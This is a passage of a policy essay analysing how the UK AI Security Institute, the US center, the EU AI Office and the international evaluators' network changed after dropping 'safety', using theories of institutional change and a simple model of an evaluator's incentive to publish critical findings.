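DSIT says that by July 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and signed access agreements with the major developers. In June a minister told the House of Lords that it was one of only a handful of organisations to receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic's documentation for the two models lists vulnerabilities that the institute found.

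The institute also publishes under its own name. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in the 2025/26 financial year, reviewed what the most advanced systems can do in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The July briefing on test budgets appeared less than a month after the US center was reportedly told to stop publishing assessments. Later in July, the two bodies released their joint study of Kimi K3.

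We can't tell from these publications what the institute leaves out. An evaluator who finds a way around a model's safeguards has a good reason to tell the developer first and the public later, if at all. A department's count of models tested also doesn't show how thorough each test was. Still, the institute clearly kept testing and publishing after it was renamed.

In October 2026 the institute began evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It was also working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

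### Conversion, a narrower focus or a new label?

The British renaming mostly changed the label, though the institute's stated focus also narrowed somewhat and it gained a team for crime. The institute kept its earlier purpose of finding out how dangerous advanced AI is, so the renaming wasn't a conversion. The AI Security Institute's official page gave its mission in November 2026 as equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", the same words DSIT had used in April 2025. Both texts are later than the renaming, so they show only that the mission hasn't changed since, not whether it changed in February 2025.

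The UK institute differs most clearly from the US center in work that promotes the industry. The US center has the task of defending American industry abroad, and Kyle gave the UK institute no comparable task. On the day of the renaming he announced an agreement with Anthropic about economic growth and public services, but he assigned it to a separate Sovereign AI unit.

Officials defended the institute in commercial terms, arguing in the February press release that it would "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake". An evaluator who is supposed to produce confidence has a reason to soften bad news. This risk existed before the institute was renamed. The institute grew out of a taskforce with a brief to promote AI, and still became a body that looks for dangers.

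The changes of 2026 are more likely to lead to conversion than the renaming was. If the AI Taskforce began to choose which models the institute tests, or to approve its reports, the institute could end up serving growth policy without any change to its written mission. None of the documents from autumn 2026 describes such an arrangement.

The British government is also adding new bodies beside the institute. It plans to spend £100 million on an AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The institute already tests models for biological risks, so the two could compete for the same specialists. They could also divide the work, with the institute measuring what models can do and the lab developing defences. The lab came with more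 money for the institute, unlike President Trump's additions around the US center.

### The EU AI Office

Unlike the two institutes, the European Union's AI Office can compel developers to cooperate. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested a model, among other duties. The Act formally gives the power to enforce these duties to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which acts through the office.

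Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Four months is too short to judge how firmly the office will use these powers. A decision on a fine comes only after requests for information, the company's reply and often an evaluation. A lack of fines by December 2026 would therefore be weak evidence of hollowing, and several years without a serious evaluation would be much stronger.

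While these powers were coming into force, EU legislators passed the Digital Omnibus, a law that postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Mostly national authorities enforce these duties, so the delay affects the AI Office less than it affects the Act as a whole. In its original proposal of November 2025, the Commission also asked legislators to give the office more central oversight of AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models.

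The postponement isn't drift, because legislators changed the rule. It may have a similar effect for a while, since companies can bring more systems into use before the duties apply. Under the decision procedure for the four mechanisms, replacing a deadline with a later one would count as a small displacement, but "postponement" is clearer. So far, none of the four mechanisms fits the office's own work on general-purpose models.

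Araujo and colleagues put the office's initial funding at €46.5 million. Drift could still come later if the Commission left its safety unit short of evaluators while every power in the Act stayed in place, and developers would soon notice the shortage.

### The international network changes its name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "safety" and "institutes" and describes a method instead of a goal. Two members can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability even if one wants to prevent attacks and the other wants to compare its companies with foreign rivals.

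The old name had never fitted the members well. Araujo and colleagues expected the EU AI Office and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre to attend the first meeting, and neither had "safety institute" in its name. By the end of 2025 the British and American members had dropped the term too. The renaming could therefore have been meant only to match the members' names.

But the old name also committed the members, at least in words, to a shared purpose. Without that commitment, a government can take part fully while its own institute turns to promoting AI. The renaming narrowed the network's stated purpose from safety to the science of testing. This falls short of conversion as long as the members' joint tests still concern dangerous capabilities, but conversion would be the better label if they turned to subjects such as business productivity.

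### Safety and promotion elsewhere

Singapore's government provided $37 million to set up the Digital Trust Centre in 2022. In May 2024 it designated the centre as the country's AI safety institute, shifting its work towards safety without changing its name. This is nearly the reverse of the British case, in which a minister changed the institute's name but left most of its work the same.

In France, innovation was part of the policy from the start, so the evaluation centre never had a purely safety-focused period. But the French government did turn the AI Safety Summit, which had begun at Bletchley, into an AI Action Summit for the Paris meeting of February 2025, and India called the next one the AI Impact Summit. Araujo and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that France might begin a "second wave" of institutes that combined safety with innovation. They thought the combination might appeal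 to developing countries, and pointed to Indian debates about AI in health, education and agriculture.

Japan and South Korea used legislation to promote AI. Japan's parliament passed a law in May 2025 to promote AI research and use, a year after the government founded its safety institute. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, supports the AI industry and also provides for a safety research institute. Legislators can thus make promotion a national goal without assigning it to the safety body. This resembles layering if the new law changes what the institute does, but the law's title is not evidence of such a change.

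### What so few cases can show

The table compares the four bodies whose changes are easiest to follow. The entries for Singapore describe the situation in 2024.

| Body | Legal basis | New name | Change of mission | Budget | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | No statute of its own; part of the Cabinet Office | February 2025 | Less on bias, more on crime; dangerous capabilities and loss of control kept | £66 million, then £60 million a year planned; £120 million added in October 2026 | Continues |
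| US center | No statute of its own; part of NIST | June 2025 and autumn 2026 | Narrowed from safety to security; defence of US industry abroad added | $10 million a year since 2024, plus a temporary loan | Restricted since June 2026, with some assessments still appearing |
| EU AI Office | The AI Act, through the Commission | None | None for general-purpose models | €46.5 million to set up; trend unclear | Codes of practice for developers |
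| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | Existing government body | None | Turned towards safety | $37 million to set up in 2022; trend unclear | Research |

The UK institute disproves the claim that losing the word "safety" always leads to hollowing, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often it does. Of the two national bodies in the table that changed their names, one has shown signs of hollowing and the other hasn't. Even if these two were a random sample from a large population of renamed bodies, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share that are later hollowed out would run from about 1 to 99 per cent.

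The British and American renamings are not independent cases. The two governments cooperate closely on AI, and they dropped "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other. The institutes also differed in size long before they were renamed, so the UK institute may have kept its evaluators because it could pay them rather than because its mission stayed closer to the original.

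The US center's budget was already $10 million in 2024, when its name still included "safety", so the renaming can't have caused the low starting budget, though it may have made an increase harder to win. The halt to its assessments came a year after the renaming but within days of an executive order on cybersecurity, so the order explains the timing better. A change of governing party doesn't explain why the two cases differ, because a Conservative government founded the UK institute and a Labour one renamed it.

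## Veto points and interpretive discretion as predictors

The British and American governments could both rewrite the goals of their AI safety bodies without legislative approval, but only the American government clearly did so. The best-known theory of institutional change that tries to predict such differences looks at how easily an institution's defenders can block a change and how much room its rules leave for interpretation. Political scientists have built two tables from these conditions, and the tables imply opposite advice about how to prevent conversion.

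### Mahoney and Thelen's table

Mahoney and Thelen ask whether the defenders of the status quo have strong or weak "veto possibilities". These can come from one powerful opponent or from many veto points, meaning places in the political process where somebody can block a change. They also ask how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing the rules. If a law pays benefits to people who are "actively seeking work", for example, officials have to decide what counts as seeking. The answers lead to four predictions:

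| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong veto possibilities** | Layering | Drift |
| **Weak veto possibilities** | Displacement | Conversion |

Where the existing rules have strong defenders, reformers can't assemble a coalition large enough to replace them. Mahoney and Thelen argue that conversion is also difficult there, because defenders can block new ways of applying the rules as well as changes to their wording. Reformers can still layer new rules alongside the old ones if the old ones are precise, and officials can neglect the old rules if they leave room for judgement. A veto does little to stop neglect, because defenders have to make somebody act. American presidents have overseen very different levels of workplace safety under the same laws, depending on how vigorously their officials enforced them.

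Where defenders are weak, reformers can change the institution directly. They have to replace precise rules, since no plausible reading would give them what they want, but they can keep vague rules and apply them differently.

An actor may have a veto over one institution but not another. An independent central bank may be able to block changes to financial rules but not to welfare policy. A congressional committee might protect an AI safety body's funding but have no say over its tasks.

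### Four kinds of change agent

Mahoney and Thelen link each mechanism to a type of person or group, defined by whether it wants to preserve the institution and whether it follows the rules. The last column applies these types to the imaginary food laboratory, whose staff test for six bacteria.

| Agent | Wants to preserve the institution? | Follows its rules? | Usual result | At the food laboratory |
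|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurrectionary | No | No | Displacement | A legislator who campaigns to scrap testing |
| Subversive | No | Yes | Layering | An official who praises the laboratory while opening a rival office |
| Parasitic symbiont | Yes | No | Drift | A producer who puts the laboratory's seal on untested food |
| Opportunist | Sometimes | Sometimes | Conversion | A director who turns the chemists to export work |

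Parasites depend on the institution they damage. In Kenya, swindlers sold fake land documents to people who trusted the genuine ones, and each fraud weakened the trust that made the next one possible. Politicians did little to stop the swindlers, and offered to protect people's property in return for political support. Subversives are harder to spot because they work within the rules. Under Brazil's authoritarian government, health activists quietly built a decentralised system inside the existing one, and the change became visible only when democracy returned.

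French employers behaved as opportunists after a Socialist government passed laws in 1981 to strengthen unions in the workplace. They used ambiguities in the laws to set up forms of staff representation that competed with the unions.

Mutualists, another kind of symbiont, break the letter of a rule to serve its purpose, as laboratory staff would if they tested for a seventh bacterium without permission.

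The types are roles, and one actor can play several, as Elon Musk did in early 2025 when his company agreed to work with the US center that his cost-cutting drive threatened. The administration looked most like an opportunist, because it threatened the center's staff and then kept the center for new purposes. The 2026 additions fit the scheme less well. Subversives hide that they want change, but President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in public. He had little reason to hide anything from a center that answers to his own Commerce Secretary.

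### Hacker's table

Hacker developed a similar table in his 2004 article on the American welfare state. He reasoned that people who dislike a policy can work within it or try to replace it. In choosing, they will consider how easily they can get what they want under the existing policy and how hard it would be to change the policy formally.

| | Hard to convert from within | Easy to convert from within |
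|---|---|---|
| **Formal change is hard** | Drift | Conversion |
| **Formal change is easy** | Layering | Revision |

If opponents can neither change a policy formally nor convert it, the policy drifts, staying the same while the world changes around it. If only formal change is blocked, they convert it, as American employers did with workplace benefits, which the government subsidised through the tax system but left employers largely free to design. If legislators can pass new laws but an old programme is hard to convert, they layer new policies on top of it, as they did with tax breaks for private retirement accounts. If neither route is blocked, the result is "revision", which is broader than displacement because it covers formal reform, replacement and elimination. Hacker's example is the 1996 welfare reform, which cut cash assistance for poor families, a group too poorly organised to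 resist.

If we treat the two pairs of conditions as equivalent, the tables disagree in all four cells. Mahoney and Thelen say they adapted their table from Hacker's 2005 chapter. *Layering and Drift* (Farrell 2005) describes that chapter as closely related to the 2004 article, but the table Mahoney and Thelen adapted may have differed from the 2004 one.

The disagreement about conversion matters most in practice. Suppose legislators protect an AI safety body with a law that is hard to repeal but describes the body's mission vaguely. According to Mahoney and Thelen's table, the stronger veto makes conversion less likely, and drift becomes the main danger. According to Hacker's, the same law makes conversion more likely, because opponents who can't abolish the body have more reason to redirect it.

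### Can the tables be reconciled?

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Mahoney and Thelen count the power to block a new interpretation as a veto. The rows of Hacker's table concern only formal change. He counts a policy's organised supporters among the barriers to converting it from within.

Once we allow for this, the two layering cells describe much the same situation. Hacker expects layering where legislators can pass new laws but the old policy has precise rules and strong supporters. Mahoney and Thelen would probably say that such supporters have a strong veto over the old rules. Both accounts therefore predict layering where defenders can save an existing programme but can't stop additions.

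The conversion cells can be reconciled in a similar way. Mahoney and Thelen are right that conversion will be difficult if defenders can block new interpretations as well as new laws, but Hacker's prediction is more plausible if they can block only new laws. One of Mahoney and Thelen's own examples supports Hacker. Judges' new readings of the US Constitution's commerce clause helped to establish labour rights in the 1930s and civil rights in the 1960s, even though the Constitution is extremely hard to amend, since three-quarters of the states must agree. Mahoney and Thelen also write that challengers who lack the power to destroy an institution may exploit its ambiguities instead, which is close to Hacker's argument.

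Hacker and colleagues give another example in their 2015 chapter. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890 to break up business trusts that acted "in restraint of trade". Corporations then persuaded federal courts that organising a union was also a restraint of trade. They didn't need a new law because the phrase was vague and the courts were willing to reinterpret it. The example doesn't prove that obstacles in Congress drove them to the courts. However, Capoccia cites the chapter in *When do institutions “bite”?* when he writes that turning to courts and agencies may be most attractive where powerful opponents block formal reform. Kathleen Thelen co-wrote both the 2015 chapter and the earlier theory, so her later view may be closer to Hacker's.

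The tables seem to describe two different processes as drift, the failure to update a precise rule and the failure to enforce a vague duty. Hacker and colleagues write that drift depends on how sensitive an institution's effects are to its surroundings, whether its design encourages updating, and how easily opponents can block an update. The US minimum wage belongs in Hacker's drift cell because it is an exact number that leaves officials nothing to interpret. Mahoney and Thelen's example of Japan's ruling party, which kept its advantage partly by failing to move parliamentary seats to the growing cities, also belongs there. Lax enforcement of workplace safety laws, by contrast, requires discretion.

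The tables still differ on institutions with weak defenders and vague rules, where Mahoney and Thelen expect conversion and Hacker expects revision. But Hacker also says that people may not bother to challenge a policy, even one that is easy to change, if they can get what they want under it with little effort. The choice between conversion and revision then depends on which takes less effort. If a minister can rewrite a body's task list by announcement, the difference may be tiny.

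Extra veto points are therefore likely to deter conversion only if somebody can use them to block a new interpretation. If they protect only the institution's legal form, they may encourage conversion.

### Measuring the two conditions in advance

It's easy to find strong vetoes after a reform has failed. To predict an outcome, we have to classify both the strength of vetoes and the degree of interpretive discretion from evidence that existed before it.

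A coder assessing vetoes should start with a specific change, such as ending publication, and list everyone whose consent it needs. Hacker draws on the political scientist George Tsebelis, who argued that change is harder when more actors must agree, when they are further apart ideologically, and when each is more united internally. A simple count can therefore mislead, since five actors who all want a change won't block it. Coding formal rules, money and interpretation separately also helps, because different people may control each.

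Discretion is harder to measure than veto points. Capoccia notes that reliable measurement is difficult unless a rule sets a precise quantity. Hacker suggests looking for unclear or inconsistent goals, poorly specified procedures, and leaders with few tools for controlling front-line staff. A more direct test would be to give several lawyers the body's mandate and a list of 20 possible tasks, and ask them independently which ones it allows. If they disagree on half the tasks, the mandate leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The coder should also ask whether officials can lawfully do nothing, since discretion over enforcement can be wide even when the text is clear.

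### Coding the three bodies

The codings below are new, and knowledge of the outcomes may have influenced them. They illustrate how the tables work but don't provide a fair test.

| Institution and date of coding | Vetoes | Discretion | Mahoney and Thelen | Hacker | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US center's task list, January 2025 | Weak | Much | Conversion | Revision | New task list and partial conversion |
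| US center's budget, 2024 | Strong | Little | Layering | Drift | Drift |
| US center's role in cyber testing, May 2026 | Weak | Much | Conversion | Revision | Layering |
| UK institute's mission, January 2025 | Weak | Much | Conversion | Revision | Slightly narrower focus |
| EU AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, August 2025 | Strong | Much, over enforcement | Drift | Conversion | No clear change |

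The US center's task list doesn't help us choose between the tables. No law set out the center's tasks, the Commerce Secretary could rewrite them, and "AI safety" was vague. The partial conversion of June 2025 fits Mahoney and Thelen's prediction. It also fits Hacker's prediction if we treat the list as the rule, because the Secretary formally replaced it.

The budget separates them better. It is an exact sum, and the Commerce Secretary can't raise it without Congress. It stayed at $10 million while the work probably became more expensive, as Hacker would expect. The center received a temporary loan, which might count as a small layer, but it didn't change the center's regular funding. Congress votes on the money every year, though, so a flat budget isn't quite the same as a rule that nobody touches.

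Neither table predicts the additions of 2026. Trump could have expanded the center's role in cyber testing or transferred it, but he added a classified process alongside it. The center had supporters in Congress and the AI industry, and counting them as a strong support coalition would change Hacker's prediction to layering. But changing the coding after the layering has happened would make the theory look better than it is. Officials may have wanted the secrecy and authority of the intelligence agencies, a motive neither table takes into account.

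The UK institute gets the same codes as the US center's task list, but ministers kept most of its mission. Both tables predict which form a change will take if powerful people want one, and British ministers seem to have wanted the testing to continue, so the UK case doesn't refute either table. But vetoes and discretion can't explain why the Americans converted their body and the British didn't unless we also know what the people in charge wanted.

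Formal change is harder for the EU AI Office, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree to amend the AI Act. The Act fixes the maximum fines, but the Commission has considerable discretion over which models to evaluate and how hard to press a developer. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so it is too early to test the predictions. If by the end of 2028 it has kept all its powers but evaluated hardly any models, that would support Mahoney and Thelen's prediction of drift. If it evaluates many models, but mainly to help European companies compete, that would support Hacker's prediction. Legislators may also change the Act again. They postponed its duties for high-risk systems less than a year after the Commission proposed the delay, which shows that veto points matter little when the actors who hold them agree.

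### Hindsight and small numbers

A critic could reasonably reject the whole exercise because the same person assigned the codes and knew the outcomes. As with the labels for the four mechanisms, the best remedy is to publish the codes before the outcome is known. For past cases, people who don't follow AI policy could code documents written before the change, with names and dates removed. This would prevent the most obvious bias, though the choice of documents could still introduce some.

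The small number of cases is a harder problem to fix. We have only three outcomes if we leave out the British and European bodies, where no clear change occurred. Mahoney and Thelen's table matches one and Hacker's matches two at best. Random guessing among four options would match at least one outcome 58 per cent of the time and at least two about 16 per cent. All three outcomes also come from the same body, so they aren't independent.

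Hall points out in *Historical Institutionalism in Rationalist and Sociological Perspective* that we don't yet know whether legislatures, firms and universities change in similar enough ways for one model to cover them all. He also argues that people hesitate to change rules when they can't predict the effects, and that they learn from experience at home and abroad. Governments with young AI safety bodies have little experience of their own, so they may copy each other, in which case a dozen renamings might reflect only a few independent decisions.

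Defenders of the theory can answer that its support comes from older cases in welfare, health care and land rights, not from AI safety bodies. A single case can also be informative if we know why officials chose one route over another. For example, it would be good evidence for Hacker's account of conversion if a Commerce Department memo from early 2025 showed that officials considered closing the center but gave it new tasks instead because they feared a fight with Congress.

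### When do institutions constrain people?

Capoccia argues that theories of gradual change explain how people transform institutions better than they explain how institutions constrain people. If powerful actors can always reinterpret the rules, the rules themselves explain very little. He also thinks the typologies based on vetoes and discretion treat change as the result of deliberate strategies by elites and leave little room for formal rules that stay stable and keep working as intended.

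He proposes two reasons why change may fail. The first is that a category can become entrenched when many connected laws and agencies use it consistently. Judges and officials then protect their reputations by keeping to its accepted meaning, and reformers have to spend years redefining it. West Germany's postwar constitution, for instance, protected the "liberal-democratic fundamental order", and legislators and judges applied that category to political parties, associations, free speech and public employment. A request to ban a far-right party failed in the early 2000s because of the number of informants police had planted in it, but the distinction between legitimate and illegitimate politics survived.

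The second is that the people in charge may control the timing of reform. Public anger fades, so they can promise to act and then wait. After several scandals over executive pay in the 2000s, French politicians called for tighter rules but left the matter to industry committees, and companies avoided substantial binding limits.

Both ideas are useful for analyzing AI safety bodies. "Safety" appeared in President Biden's executive order and in the names of the US center and its consortium, but all were less than 15 months old when Trump took office, and his administration could revoke or rename them. On Capoccia's account, a category this new would offer little resistance to change. His argument about timing may apply to the center's publication halt. Senator Ted Budd and Representative Ro Khanna objected in the summer of 2026, but the administration decides when the halt ends and can wait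 for attention to fade. Capoccia describes incumbents who resist a change, whereas these officials imposed one, but once the halt was in place, it became the status quo that they could defend by waiting.

Mahoney and Thelen could reply that strong vetoes and precise rules are already constraints, so their theory doesn't imply that institutions are endlessly flexible. Capoccia also presents his two factors as an addition to theories like theirs, not a replacement. At least one of these factors can be measured in advance. He describes an index by Evan Lieberman and Prerna Singh that gives a country one point for each of nine policy areas, such as the census and marriage law, in which the state uses ethnic categories. A similar index could count the laws and agencies that use "AI safety" in the same sense. The UK institute shows the need for a prediction of "no change", but it doesn't confirm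 Capoccia's explanation, because ministers' preferences rather than entrenched rules seem to have preserved its mission.

### People who defend an institution

The four types of change agent leave out the people who resist change. Mandelkern and Koreh (2016) call these people "continuity agents" in *Continuity Agents, Institutionally-Embedded Political Conflicts, and the Contingent Evolvement of Gradual Change*. They studied two welfare reforms that Israel's Ministry of Finance and its allies introduced gradually. One stalled and the other was completely reversed. They argue that the outcome of layering or conversion depends on which side makes better use of existing institutions and builds the stronger coalition. The cases show that gradual change can stall or be reversed, but two failed reforms in one country can't show how often defenders succeed.

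The US center has had continuity agents too, in Congress and the technology industry. They helped it survive the staff cuts of early 2025, and some have since sought more funding for it or a law establishing it.

The veto condition in Mahoney and Thelen's table measures whether defenders have the power to veto a change, but not whether they use it. Coders could fill this gap by noting, before the outcome, which defenders have publicly committed themselves and what exactly they want to protect.

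People can defend a body's existence without defending its original goals. Brad Carson, whose advocacy group supported the center, welcomed the June 2025 change as a continuation of its core mission. Supporters like him make a body harder to abolish, but they may accept new tasks for it to help it survive. On Hacker's account, this combination makes conversion more likely.

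## Dependence on developers' voluntary cooperation

OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the US center tests, has urged officials to preserve the center's power. The center can't demand those models, so it depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines. A safety body in this position might change its goals to stay on good terms with developers, even without an order from a minister.

### The argument, step by step

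1. The body needs access to developers' models, including unreleased ones, to do its main job.
2. Developers can withdraw that access.
3. The body therefore avoids anything that would cost it access, such as publishing an embarrassing result.
4. Over time, its tasks become the ones that developers welcome.

The last two steps can happen without bribery or bad faith. A manager might hold back a critical report until the developer has delivered its next model, then delay it again for the same reason. Staff would notice which projects go smoothly and propose more of them. After a few years, the body might mostly help developers fix their products before launch, which is useful but is a different job from telling the public how dangerous those products are.

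Regulatory capture occurs when an industry comes to steer the agency that oversees it. In the classic account, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and have it designed for their own benefit. The US center has less to offer an industry than the agencies Stigler had in mind, because it can't set prices or keep out competitors. But companies can also withhold information from it more easily, because it lacks the power regulators usually have to compel disclosure.

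### What each side provides

Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the center in August 2024. The memoranda set up a framework for the center to receive major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. SC Magazine reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought it important that such testing "happens at the national level".

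Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI announced their agreements with the center in May 2026. White House officials reportedly had the announcement taken down, but NIST had also sent it in an email bulletin. Evaluators from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts that the center convenes, so other parts of the government will probably learn a developer's results.

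The center's research partners signed a different kind of contract, a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets the government and a private organisation do research together. Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, announced its agreement in February 2025. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing data the owner doesn't want to hand over, followed in March 2026. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes a plan to use this software for evaluations in which the model, the data or the test questions stay confidential.

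| Partner | Form of agreement | What the partner provides | What the center provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 2024 | Memoranda of understanding | Major new models, before and after release | Tests, joint research and suggestions for safety improvements |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, 2026 | Agreements of unspecified legal form | Models before and after release, often with weaker safeguards | Tests, research and information-sharing |
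| Scale AI, 2025 | Research agreement | Skill and staff for building tests | Knowledge of the risks |
| OpenMined, 2026 | Research agreement | Software for confidential evaluations | Joint research on evaluation methods |

The research agreements could make the center somewhat less dependent on developers. With Scale's help, the center gains test questions that no model has seen. OpenMined's software could also make it easier for developers to grant access, because they would have to reveal less, but it wouldn't help with a developer that fears the test results.

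### Publication, confidentiality and termination

NIST did not explain in either announcement who may publish test results, what the center must keep secret, or how a developer can end an agreement. The agreements do not appear to be public. NIST wrote in 2026 only that the parties had drafted the newer ones to be flexible enough to respond to rapid progress in AI.

A few of the terms are known from other sources. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the 2024 memoranda are not legally binding, so either company could presumably leave without breaking the law. The Congressional Research Service noted that the memoranda did not provide for public transparency, but the center was evidently free to publish some results because, under its original name, it released accounts of joint pre-deployment tests with the UK institute.

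Less is known about the research agreements. Scale published its first benchmark in October 2026, but its head of policy told FedScoop that he couldn't give details of other work with the center. OpenMined's research is about confidentiality, but that topic isn't evidence about the terms of its contract.

Freedom-of-information requests might uncover more. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested records on the White House's secret testing framework and sued for them. The government released 132 pages, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. A request for the developers' agreements could face similar problems, especially if the companies claimed that the terms contained trade secrets.

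### A model of the decision to publish

A simple model shows when the third step of the argument should hold. Suppose publishing a critical finding is worth *b* to the body. With probability *p*, the developer responds by cutting off access for good, starting in the next period. Access is worth *v* in each period, and the body multiplies the value of each later period by a discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1. The lost access is then worth *dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* and so on, which adds up to *dv*/(1 − *d*). The body publishes if

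*b* > *p* × *d* × *v* / (1 − *d*).

Let *b* be 10, *v* be 4 and *d* be 0.8. The body then loses 16 if it loses access for good. Its expected loss is 8 if *p* is 0.5, so it publishes, and 11.2 if *p* is 0.7, so it stays silent. The tipping point is at *p* = 0.625. The table keeps *b* at 10 and *v* at 4 and varies the other assumptions.

| Situation | *p* | *d* | Expected cost | Does the body publish? |
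|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant developer | 0.5 | 0.8 | 8 | Yes |
| Sensitive developer | 0.7 | 0.8 | 11.2 | No |
| Sensitive developer that relents after two periods | 0.7 | 0.8 | 4 | Yes |
| Tolerant developer, more patient body | 0.5 | 0.9 | 18 | No |
| Body with a legal right of access | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Yes |

In the fourth row, a body that cares more about the future is easier to silence because it has more to lose. By contrast, a director who expected the government to close the body next year might publish everything.

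A legal right of access works mainly by lowering *p*, since the developer can no longer simply refuse. I set *p* at 0.1 instead of zero because a company can still delay, argue about what the law covers, or send a model without the technical help evaluators need.

The outcome also depends on how much of *v*, the value of access, the law secures. If the law guaranteed half of it and left the rest to goodwill, the sensitive developer could withdraw only 2 per period. The expected loss would fall from 11.2 to 5.6, so the body would publish.

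The model leaves out what the developer stands to lose. A company that cuts off a government evaluator loses free testing and some of its reputation, especially if its competitors continue to cooperate. The evaluator can use this to lower *p* by publishing reports on every developer on the same schedule, so that no company can treat a report as an attack.

### Does the center need access, and can developers refuse it?

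The center needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models and versions with their safeguards removed. It can test models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's, without that cooperation, and it can do some testing of commercial models after release as an ordinary customer. If a developer withdrew, the center could still do this testing, but it would lose access to the developer's models just before release, when a warning is most useful.

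Cooperation is voluntary on paper, but refusing may be risky in practice. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer. The Commerce Department formally made the decision on Anthropic's models. A company that fears such treatment has a reason to keep the department's technical experts well informed. That reason is weaker if, as Transformer argued, those experts have little influence.

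Developers can also turn to other evaluators. According to the Associated Press, they can hire private firms, limit what these firms see and stop using them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, so that an auditor wouldn't have to please a developer to get the next job. Participating companies would pay fees into the system. The proposal would do less for the center, which depends on developers for access rather than payment.

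OpenAI supports the center and has also asked the government to make testing mandatory. In June 2026 the company proposed that the center carry out mandatory evaluations of the most capable models, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. In September it asked Congress for national rules including "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. This suggests that OpenAI does not rely on the threat of withdrawing from testing, since mandatory rules would remove that threat.

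But the evaluator OpenAI proposed in June would have limited power. The center would recommend ways to reduce risks but "not … approve or block deployments", and federal law would override state laws on the same risks. A large company asking for rules that it can afford and has helped to design is consistent with Stigler's theory of regulation. The September request may be tougher, since a gate suggests that some models would have to wait, though much depends on who decides when they can proceed.

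### Does the center hold back, and have its tasks changed?

The UK institute provides the best evidence against the third premise. It relies on voluntary access too, yet OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documentation lists vulnerabilities that it found. The institute has also published criticism itself, reporting in its Frontier AI Trends Report that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. Developers continued to give it new models.

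This evidence is limited because a developer decides what goes into its own documentation and can wait to mention a flaw until it has fixed it. A finding about every system also embarrasses no single company. The harder test would be for the institute to publish, under its own name, a finding that one company's new model was much more dangerous than its competitors' and that the company had not fixed the problem.

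The US center's findings have also reached the public through developers. In September 2025 NIST referred readers to blog posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described security improvements they had made because of the center's work with the UK institute. The center had therefore found flaws in American systems, and the companies were willing to credit it, but they described the findings themselves and presented them as improvements.

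The center's publications fit the third premise better. As of June 2026, NIST's list of named-model evaluations since the 2025 renaming included only DeepSeek's models, which the center could test without the developer's permission. The accounts of joint pre-deployment tests date from before the renaming. The center may have feared losing access to American models, its political superiors may have told it to assess foreign competitors, or it may have kept results secret because the models were unreleased. The list alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

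The research agreements offer little support for the fourth premise. The government chose chemistry as the subject of Scale's first benchmark, and the results reflected poorly on developers. Scale found that models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. Sehwag, the company's research lead, had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they didn't. OpenMined's project is closer to what developers might welcome, since NIST mentioned measuring productivity gains as one possible use.

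In June 2025, the Commerce Secretary added the task of defending American technology against foreign regulation. Developers probably welcomed this task more than any other, because it helps them directly. But he also had political reasons to add it, so developers may not have brought it about.

### Developers' influence or political direction?

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard for proving capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a book they edited in 2014. Someone who alleges capture should explain what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and provide evidence that the industry sought this change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it. An outcome that benefits companies is not enough, because companies and the public sometimes want the same thing, and politicians can favour an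 industry for their own reasons.

The halt to publication in June 2026 doesn't meet this standard. The public has an interest in knowing how dangerous AI models are, even if some details should stay secret, so the first condition is easy to satisfy. The second is debatable, since developers may dislike bad results but can also use good ones in their marketing. The third is where the case fails on current evidence:

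| Question | Expected under pressure from developers | Expected under political direction | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for silence? | A developer, perhaps privately | Officials | White House officials |
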